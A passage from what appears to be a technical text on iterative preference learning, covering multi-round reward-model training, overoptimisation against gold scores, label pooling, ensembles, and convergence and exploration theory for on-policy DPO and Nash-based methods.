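Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data, restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round. By round four, the datasets looked like this:

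| Dataset | Number of labels | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest labels only | 1,000 | The policy from round three |
| Constant-size sample | 1,000 | 250 from the supervised model and 250 from each of the three later policies |
| All labels | 4,000 | 1,000 from the supervised model and 1,000 from each of the three later policies |

In round one, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. A reward has no natural zero, so the negative sign alone doesn't prove that these policies were worse than the supervised model. By round four, the collapse no longer occurred with any of the three datasets. Using all the labels gave the highest gold scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, and had already done so in round two. The sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone. The scores are shown only as curves, so the exact size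 of these differences is hard to judge.

### Label age and label count

By round four, the full set has four times as many labels as the newest batch, and its labels are older on average. Its advantage over the newest batch could therefore come from either difference. The constant-size sample helps separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their age.

The sample and the newest batch both have 1,000 labels, but three quarters of the sample comes from earlier rounds. The sample did at least as well as the newest batch, so the older labels did no visible harm. The full set has the same mix of old and new labels as the sample but is four times as large, so its better performance is good evidence that the number of labels matters.

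It also matters which policy wrote the compared responses. In round four, the newest-only proxy had as many labels as the round-one proxy, and its policy started from the same supervised model. Only the source of the responses had changed, yet the collapse at high KL disappeared. This agrees with the equal-size comparison by Bai and colleagues, and the cause is easier to identify here because the judge stayed the same.

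These results come close to the test that the Atari work lacked. Keeping only the newest 1,000 labels strictly limits the label buffer, and removing that limit improved the policy under the same labelling schedule. However, the newest-only setting had four seeds instead of eight, so its small deficit against the sample is uncertain. Each method also trained its own policies in earlier rounds, so by round four the three datasets differed in their responses as well as their size.

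The larger dataset also meant more training. Every proxy was trained for five passes over its data in batches of 32, or about 156 updates for 1,000 labels and 625 for 4,000. Some of the gain could come from the extra updates. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from repeating the same comparisons four times, which makes this less likely, but their models and datasets were larger.

The gain may also be unusually large with so few labels. Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels. The full set reached 2,000 in round two, while the other two datasets stayed at 1,000. A developer who already has 100,000 labels might gain less from keeping four times as many.

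The experiment lacks a control proxy trained on 4,000 labels that all compare the supervised model's responses. This control would show how much of the benefit a developer could get by buying more labels at the start. The newest-only result suggests that extra early labels wouldn't fully replace later ones, but it doesn't show how the two would compare for the same labelling budget.

Wolf and colleagues checked whether repeated instructions weakened the sample. If the rounds share the same 1,000 instructions, drawing 250 at random from each of four rounds covers only about 68% of them. A version in which every instruction appeared exactly once did only slightly better between 100 and 250 nats. Most of the full set's advantage must therefore come from something other than covering more instructions.

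### How old labels can stop a cycle

Repeated rounds don't necessarily converge, even with unlimited labels. Wolf and colleagues use the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later train on. In this theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's responses and refitting gives the same reward model again. Repeated refitting reaches a unique stable model at a steady rate if three conditions hold:

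- The loss changes smoothly with the parameters and the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount.
- A small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses that the policy produces.

Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates the last condition, because a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy. A neural reward model usually violates strong convexity as well.

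The earlier parabola example shows what goes wrong. The true reward is 2a − a², and the reward model is a straight line. Suppose the policy starts each round with actions normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the KL penalty has β = 0.5. Training on a line with slope w then moves the policy's centre to w/2. Refitting the line to labels around a centre c gives a slope of 2 − 2c.

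In the first round the slope is 2, so the policy moves to 1. The newest labels give a slope of 0, so in the next round the restarted policy stays at 0. The labels from that round give a slope of 2 again, so the policy alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

If each fit uses all the labels collected so far, the second fit has a slope of 1, because half of the labels come from around 0 and half from around 1. The policy moves to 0.5. The three sets of labels then have an average centre of 0.5, so the slope stays at 1 and the policy stays at 0.5. The best policy for the true reward under the same penalty would also be centred at 0.5.

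Labels are unlimited in this example, so their number doesn't affect the result. An equal sample from each round would work as well as the full set, because mixing old and new labels damps the swings. This could help explain why the constant-size sample slightly outperformed the newest labels in the experiment, although a difference that small may also be due to chance.

In the Atari section, by contrast, old labels made a policy near 1 overshoot. That policy continued from where it was, so it only needed the reward model to have the right slope there. Much like the relearners of McKinney and colleagues, a policy that restarts every round needs a reward model that works along the whole route from the supervised model, and old labels cover the beginning of that route.

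### Restarting or continuing the policy

Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the supervised model with two alternatives. One simply continues from the previous round's final policy. The other moves the network's weights part of the way towards that policy:

next starting policy = (1 − η) × previous starting policy + η × previous final policy

With η = 0 this always restarts from the supervised model, and with η = 1 it continues from the last policy.

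Restarting was the most robust. Policies that continued often failed to recover once they had overoptimised an earlier reward model. When they used the constant-size sample, they overoptimised again in round two, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. With the same kind of sample, policies that restarted improved in every round. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the worst runs didn't recover, and interpolation never caught up with restarting.

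A continuing policy keeps its old mistakes in the next round, and prolonged training also makes its responses less varied. If it writes nearly the same answer twice, comparing the two gives the reward model little information, even though the labels are new. Bai and colleagues also worried about this loss of variety, so they deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training, to show crowdworkers a wider range of responses.

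The KL penalty offers little protection here. In the interpolation runs, it measured the policy's distance from each round's starting policy, so it no longer pulled the policy back towards the supervised model.

Ackermann and colleagues got the opposite result when they continued from the latest policy and moved the KL reference with it. Their reward model had a billion parameters and was trained on about 278,000 comparisons, so it probably had fewer errors for the policy to exploit. The interpolation results improved substantially when Wolf and colleagues used the 160-million-parameter proxy, which fits this explanation. Restarting may therefore be safer when the reward model is weak, but it is not always better.

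A restart discards earlier policy training. *CharacterFlywheel* partly avoids this loss. The developers started supervised training from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint for each model update, but the examples included newly regenerated, high-scoring responses to recent prompts. The new policy could learn from what earlier models had done well without inheriting their weights. Because the reward model helps choose the examples, its mistakes can still carry over to the new policy.

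### Combining reward models from several rounds

Instead of pooling the labels, a developer can keep one reward model from each round and combine them. Besides the usual ensemble, which averages the models' scores, Wolf and colleagues tried two other methods:

- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the scores, so a response does well only if every model rates it highly.
- Weight averaging takes the average of the models' parameters to make a single network.

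With 70-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble and weight averaging clearly improved on round one, but neither did much better than the newest reward model alone. Weight averaging differed noticeably from the ensemble only at intermediate KL. Neither matched a single proxy trained on all the labels. By round four, the ensemble's four models have been trained on as many labels in total as that single proxy, but each was trained on only 1,000 labels, from a different policy, and has to extrapolate to the other policies' responses.

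Averaging helped in the grid world of McKinney and colleagues, but here many of the errors are systematic. In the parabola example, averaging a line fitted near 0 with a line fitted near 1 gives a line with a slope of 1, which is wrong near both points. The average of two straight lines is always another straight line, but a flexible reward model can learn the curve from the labels in both regions.

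*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for ensembles within a single round. Combining conservative optimisation of an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. The models in these ensembles didn't come from rounds with very different responses, so disagreement between them was probably a better sign of uncertainty.

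In the four-round experiment, increasing the proxies from 70 million to 160 million parameters generally raised gold scores, most of all for the ensemble and worst-case optimisation. By round four, these two methods came close to the results from pooling all the labels. A larger network may extrapolate better from its own round to the others, which would make its scores more useful, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

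Pooling the labels is simpler and adds a modest amount of training over a few rounds. Training a new proxy on all the labels so far uses 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 labels in the four rounds, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the newest-only method. Over 50 rounds, the total would be about 25 times that of the newest-only method. An ensemble avoids retraining on old labels, but each of its models must score every response.

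### What four rounds leave unsolved

The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods improved little after round three. Every method still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after round four.

Average scores can hide part of the problem, because a policy learns most from the responses that its reward model rates highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. With all the labels, the two distributions first became more alike during training and then moved apart at high KL. This happened in every round, fastest in the first.

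This measure doesn't check whether the two models give high scores to the same responses. If gold scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a proxy can reverse the ranking completely and still have the same distribution, which gives a distance of zero. In the final round, the distance stayed low when only the newest labels were used, even though the resulting policies earned less gold reward than policies trained with all the labels. The gold score is therefore a better way to judge which method worked.

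The curves are also harder to interpret at high KL, because the averages at 250 nats may include fewer runs than those at 50 nats. Wolf and colleagues grouped the results by KL divergence before averaging over seeds, so a run contributes at 250 nats only if its policy moved that far.

All the models are small by current standards. People may find good responses harder to compare than poor ones, a difficulty the gold model doesn't have. Human labels are also much noisier. In the project by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

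Noise can also hide whether a new reward model is better than the last. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each test pair. A reward model scored 59.0% before training on such labels and 60.2% after, when tested against one randomly chosen annotator per pair. On the pairs where all three agreed, its score rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer with only one label per test pair could easily have concluded that the new data had hardly helped.

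The instructions in the four-round experiment were also single requests, so the policy couldn't change its own prompts as a chat model does. Every round added 1,000 labels, so the experiment doesn't show how large a new batch has to be to make another round worthwhile. Recent theory of on-policy learning addresses this question.

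## On-policy preference learning and its batch-size threshold

Developers who collect comparisons in rounds must choose how many to include in each batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that training on the current policy's own responses converges quickly if every batch exceeds a certain size. They give no guarantee for smaller batches. Their proof covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

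### The reward implied by a policy

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the result behind the earlier rare-response example. Under a KL penalty of β, the best policy gives each response the probability

reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

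Judges compare two responses to the same prompt, so the Z term is the same for both and cancels. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the log ratio, and adjusts the policy to predict the judges' choices as well as possible.

Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often, and judges prefer A 73% of the time. The reward gap is then 1. With β = 0.1, the fitted policy makes A about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as B. If sampling error raises the estimated gap to 1.1, that ratio rises to about 60,000.

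DPO trains with the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model, so it has the same statistical problems. The comparisons have to cover the responses that matter, and the model class has to contain the right policy instead of the right reward function.

### What the proof assumes

Like Zhu and colleagues in their work on fixed datasets, Kim and colleagues use a linear model. For each response, the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy is a weighted sum of d known features, plus a constant for each prompt. The list of weights, θ, has length at most R. Training starts at θ = 0, which is the reference policy, and tries to reach θ\*, the weights of the best policy under the KL penalty. The proof has four main assumptions:

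- Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The best policy is in the model class.
- The best policy's responses vary along every feature.
- Coverage worsens fairly smoothly with distance from θ\*. If it doesn't, a smooth upper bound can take its place.

A response's implied reward is β times its weighted sum, so R is roughly the largest reward divided by β. For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues set β to about 1/R, which keeps rewards between about −1 and 1.

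The coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under two policies. Suppose the best policy includes a quotation in half of its responses and the current policy does so in one in a thousand. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so the coefficient for this feature is about 250. With several features, the coefficient is the largest such ratio in any direction in feature space. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient among policies within a distance r of θ\*. C(r) equals 1 at the best policy, where r = 0, and never exceeds e^(2r). C without an argument means C(R), which covers every possible starting distance.

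### How many comparisons each method needs

When all the comparisons come from the reference policy, no method can do better in the worst case than order

C / ε²

comparisons for an error of ε in θ. The proof uses a single prompt with d possible responses, which the best policy gives almost equally often but some of which the reference policy hardly ever writes. Only about one comparison in C then has any bearing on those rare responses, so learning about them takes C times as many labels as usual.

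On-policy DPO, which labels new responses from the latest policy in each round, needs only order

C × ln(1/ε)

according to the summary of the result. Take R = 5 and ε = 0.01. C is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives about 220 million comparisons offline and 100,000 on-policy, with constants omitted.

The full on-policy result also has a term of order R²/ε², which comes to 250,000 at these values, and the larger of the two terms decides the total. The 1/ε² remains in on-policy training because judges give noisy answers even when coverage is perfect, but it is no longer multiplied by C.

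An error of 0.01 in θ is also a very strict target. The loss in the policy's KL-penalised reward is β times its KL divergence from the best policy, and that divergence is at most ε². With β = 0.2, the counts are:

| Error in θ | Loss in points, at most | Offline | On-policy, coverage term | On-policy, precision term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 220 million | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.2 million | 51,000 | 2,500 |
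| 0.22 | 0.01 | 460,000 | 33,000 | 520 |

A developer willing to accept a loss of 0.01 points gains a factor of about 14, compared with nearly 900 in the top row.

The value of 22,000 for C is a loose upper limit. In the example behind the lower bound, with error measured as ordinary distance, C is about 1,200 divided by the number of responses, which reduces the lower bound for ε = 0.01 from 220 million comparisons to about 12 million. Kim and colleagues say that C may grow only polynomially with R in some problems. In others it could be very large, because halving β with the same rewards doubles R and squares the limit, from 22,000 to about 490 million.

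### Why a large batch makes the next one better

The policy stays fixed while the developer collects a batch, so the comparisons in that batch are independent draws from one distribution. The usual theory therefore applies to each round separately, and it limits the new policy's distance from θ\* by

(new distance)² ≤ A × C(old distance) / n

where n is the batch size and A depends on the number of features, β and the allowed chance of failure. If the policy gets closer to θ\*, C falls, and the same number of comparisons gives a more accurate fit in the next round.

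Suppose the policy starts at a distance of 5, C(r) is as large as e^(2r), and n is just large enough to halve the distance in the first round. Treating A as fixed, the limits are:

| Round | Distance from θ\* | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.03 |

Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first round. At the batch-size threshold, which is a quarter of this batch size, the formula gives a distance of 5 again after the first round and every later round. The policy might still improve with smaller batches, since the formula gives only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

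The threshold is of order C, but its constants are far too large to use for planning. With 10 features, β = 0.2, ten rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 900 billion comparisons per batch to halve the error each round. Even with perfect coverage, it requires about 28 million. The theorem helps explain why fresh responses help, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 5,000 comparisons are enough.

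The same formula gives a reason to change the batch size during training. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the distance r by a fixed proportion is proportional to C(r)/r². If C(r) is e^(2r), C(r)/r² is about 880 at a distance of 5, 7 at a distance of 1 and 10,000 at a distance of 0.01. Labels are therefore needed most in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when the remaining errors are small. Kim and colleagues prove that shrinking batches followed by one large final batch can remove the extra factor of ln(1/ε), under a slightly stronger assumption about how fast C grows.

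### Small batches and discarded labels

The algorithm in the proof fits each new policy to the newest batch alone, so the distance in the table above stops falling at about 0.017. Further rounds replace one batch of well-chosen comparisons with another of the same quality. Pooling 100 such batches would reduce the distance to about a tenth of that.

Discarding old labels does the most harm when batches are small. Suppose the threshold is 22,000 labels per batch and the developer can collect 100,000 in total. Splitting them into four batches of 25,000 meets the threshold, but splitting them into a hundred batches of 1,000 does not, because each fit then uses only 1,000 labels.

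Pooling comparisons across rounds would give every later fit far more data, and it worked best in the four-round experiment. But the theorem doesn't cover pooling, because the comparisons then come from several policies, each of which depends on earlier labels. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best possible fit to its batch, so it doesn't cover training that takes only a few small gradient steps per batch.

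### Choosing comparisons that make two rounds enough

If the developer can choose which responses to compare, the number of comparisons need not depend on C. Kim and colleagues use a G-optimal design, a set of sampling probabilities that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that with d features, some design keeps the squared coverage term zᵀΣ⁻¹z from the fixed-dataset analysis at or below d for every response. With ten features, a good design lowers the limit to 10, compared with 10,000 for the rarest feature in the earlier example.

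Comparisons need a more complicated design, because the judge sees two responses to one prompt and only the difference between them counts. Kim and colleagues build one design over the responses to each prompt and another that sets how often to use each prompt. They prove a bound of d² for the combination and leave open whether d is possible.

Half of each batch then comes from the design and half from the current policy. After the first round, the design has made the estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the new policy covers the best policy's responses well. The second batch uses that coverage to make the estimate precise where it matters. Each batch needs order

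d × R² / ε²

comparisons, with the error now weighted by how much each feature varies under the best policy. For ten features and the earlier R and ε, this is 2.5 million. On-policy DPO needs less than that at R = 5, but the limit on C grows exponentially with R, while this number grows only with its square.

Developers can compute the design, and label its half of the data, before training. Computing it is harder for a language model, because the method needs a separate design for every prompt, over all possible responses. Like Zhu and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs, the design may also waste labels on nonsensical responses. Kim and colleagues didn't include it in their language-model experiments.

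### Experiments with fresh responses

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five rounds of on-policy DPO, a larger reward model labelled two new summaries per post. Ordinary DPO instead made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, while ordinary DPO levelled off and then got worse after its first pass.

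The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, again with a reward model as the judge. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

Neither experiment tests the predicted difference in sample counts. The theorem compares the two methods at equal numbers of labels, but on-policy DPO received new labels in every round and had received five times as many as ordinary DPO by the end of the summarisation runs. A fair test would give ordinary DPO the same total by adding comparisons from the original model. The chat results also lack a measure of variation between runs, and the gap of 4.2 points shrinks to 2.4 without the adjustment for length.

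When a reward model is used to compare responses, converting its scores into choices loses information. Kim and colleagues also analyse reward distillation, which fits the policy's log ratios directly to the differences in score. The error then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until the reward model's error dominates. Their two on-policy distillation methods reached 44.0% and 44.1% on the chat test, slightly below on-policy DPO.

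An older distillation method, REBEL, penalizes KL divergence from the previous round's policy. If each round reached its optimum, K rounds would multiply the original probabilities by e^(K × reward/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. The policy would eventually give only the highest-scoring response. REBEL's win rate did fall slightly, from 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five. Ackermann and colleagues moved the KL reference between stages, which also weakens the penalty and may explain some of their gain.

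### Good responses that the policy never writes

On-policy sampling can improve coverage only after the policy has produced a useful response to compare. Suppose the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.01 and one response is a point better than the alternative, but the reference policy generates it once in a billion times. The optimal policy would give this response almost every time, since the KL penalty for doing so is only about 0.2 points. But a developer who samples one pair per round would need about 500 million rounds to see it, and until then DPO has no comparison showing that it is better.

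Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turn this into a lower bound. For a problem with only two responses and β below about 0.087, they show that some reference policy can keep online DPO at least an eighth of a point below the best policy for

½ × e^(1/(8β))

rounds, with at least a constant probability. Each round adds one comparison, and their version of DPO keeps all of them. Pooling labels doesn't help when none of them includes the good response.

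This agrees with the result on fast convergence. R is roughly the largest reward divided by β, so C can also grow exponentially as β falls. Kim and colleagues accept that both offline and on-policy DPO may need that many comparisons before they start to learn. Their theorem describes how quickly the error falls after that. The early online proofs relied on deliberate exploration to find such responses, which on-policy DPO does not do.

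### Bonuses for trying something new

Xie and colleagues add exploration to DPO with one extra term. Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and adds to the loss

α × the sum of log(new policy's probability of each reference response)

Training minimises the loss, so this term lowers the probability of whatever the reference policy writes. In the two-response example, the only other option is the rare good response, so the policy soon tries it and the judge's answer shows that it is better.

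A language model can produce countless responses, most of them nonsense. XPO's guarantee therefore depends on coverability, which is how well the best sampling distribution covers all the policies under consideration. The guarantee doesn't require the reference policy to have good coverage, and it avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. In a small experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

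Some of these bonuses may have no effect, according to Li, Oh and Li (2025) in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They examine a bonus that favours reward functions with a higher best achievable KL-penalised score, in order to make the reward model optimistic about responses that nobody has compared. But adding 100 to every reward also raises that score by 100, without changing any predicted choice or the resulting policy. Li, Oh and Li prove that, with the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. With several other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy towards responses that the reference policy already produces often.

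The extra term in XPO doesn't have this fault, because it acts on the policy's probabilities, which a constant can't change. If the rewards must average zero over the reference policy's responses, they can't all be raised by 100, and the optimistic bonus becomes the XPO term. The proof is therefore an argument against leaving the constant free, not against exploration. Li, Oh and Li propose a family of bonuses that favour rarely written responses under a range of penalties, and report better results than earlier bonuses on language-model tasks.

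### Why greedy sampling also has a guarantee

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. Its algorithm uses no exploration bonus. Each round, it fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, computes the best policy for that model under the KL penalty, and collects a comparison between one response from this policy and one from the reference policy. Its total regret over T rounds grows only as log T, and in the offline setting it needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to reach a loss of ε.

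This is because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can be more than e^(1/β) times as probable under the best policy as under the reference policy. The algorithm always takes half of its responses from the reference policy, so any response that the best policy often gives must eventually appear among them.

The 1/ε doesn't conflict with the 1/ε² of Kim and colleagues either, because the first ε is a loss in penalised reward and the second is an error in the reward or in θ. Under a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error when the error is small, so halving the loss takes about twice as many comparisons and halving the error takes about four times as many.

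Waiting for samples from the reference policy can take exponentially long, and the regret bound includes a factor of e^(1/β) for this. Here is that factor beside the lower bound for online DPO:

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lower bound | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 130,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.005 | 36 billion | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

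With β = 1, greedy sampling is enough because it soon finds a good response whatever the reference policy. With β = 0.01, the regret bound for greedy sampling is larger than the worst possible regret for any feasible number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing in practice. "Provably efficient" here describes how regret grows with T when β is fixed, whereas Xie and colleagues study what happens as β gets small.

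The simulations in the greedy-sampling work used β = 1, six actions and five-dimensional features. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods with bonuses, with slightly higher regret by the end. Since no action can become more than 2.7 times as probable in that setting, these results don't show whether exploration matters for a language model trained with a weak penalty.

The gap between the two columns is also very wide. At β = 0.05, which is within the range developers use, the lower bound covers only six rounds, while the upper bound has a factor of 490 million. Neither number can be used to predict the outcome of a particular training run, which depends mostly on how often the starting model writes good responses. A developer can partly check this by sampling many responses and having people judge the best ones.

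### Judges with cyclic preferences

All the DPO results above assume Bradley–Terry preferences. When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium instead. In this setting, the equilibrium is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, after accounting for both policies' KL penalties.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the case for greedy sampling to this setting. Its model gives each response d features and each pair of features a weight, which lets preferences form cycles. If the penalty curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, a small error in the weights causes a loss proportional to the error's square. Regret can therefore grow as slowly as (log T)² with many penalties besides the KL divergence. The bound includes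 a factor of d⁴, which is 10,000 for ten features, and rises as feature coverage gets worse. The proof assumes this coverage is above zero.

Rare responses are a problem here too. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a standard method, INPO, makes no useful progress until its total number of samples reaches about e^(1/(4β)), times a factor that depends on the allowed chance of failure. With β = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 900 million samples. They also say that existing greedy-sampling guarantees for general preferences still depend exponentially on 1/β under the KL penalty.

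Here the policy has to find good responses and also do well against opponents it hasn't faced. ENPO therefore trains a second policy to produce responses where the existing data constrain the first one least. This removes the exponential dependence, but the number of comparisons per round grows as the cube of the round number, so round 100 alone would need about a million. A second version, BENPO, lowers the regret to order log T, but it has to solve a game exactly in every round.

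For language models, Nan and colleagues use a cheaper approximation called DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each, and repeated every setting three times. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and XPO reached 40.8%. The other two methods depended heavily on the training settings:

| Method | Default step size, β = 0.0025 | Step size eight times as large, β = 0.000625 |
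|---|---|---|
| INPO | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| DENPO | 44.3% | 47.9% |

DENPO's main advantage is that it still works with large steps and a very weak penalty. It has one term that stabilises training and another that encourages exploration, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The training labels also came from a reward model, so the judge's underlying preferences had no cycles.

INPO's result at the default setting is more informative about exploration. With β = 0.0025, e^(1/(4β)) is about 3 × 10⁴³. INPO generated about 480,000 responses with no exploration bonus, yet it raised the win rate by 17 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct evidently wrote enough good responses for ordinary sampling to find them. Exploration would matter more if the starting model almost never wrote the best kinds of response, but a chat benchmark like this one can't measure how many of those INPO missed.
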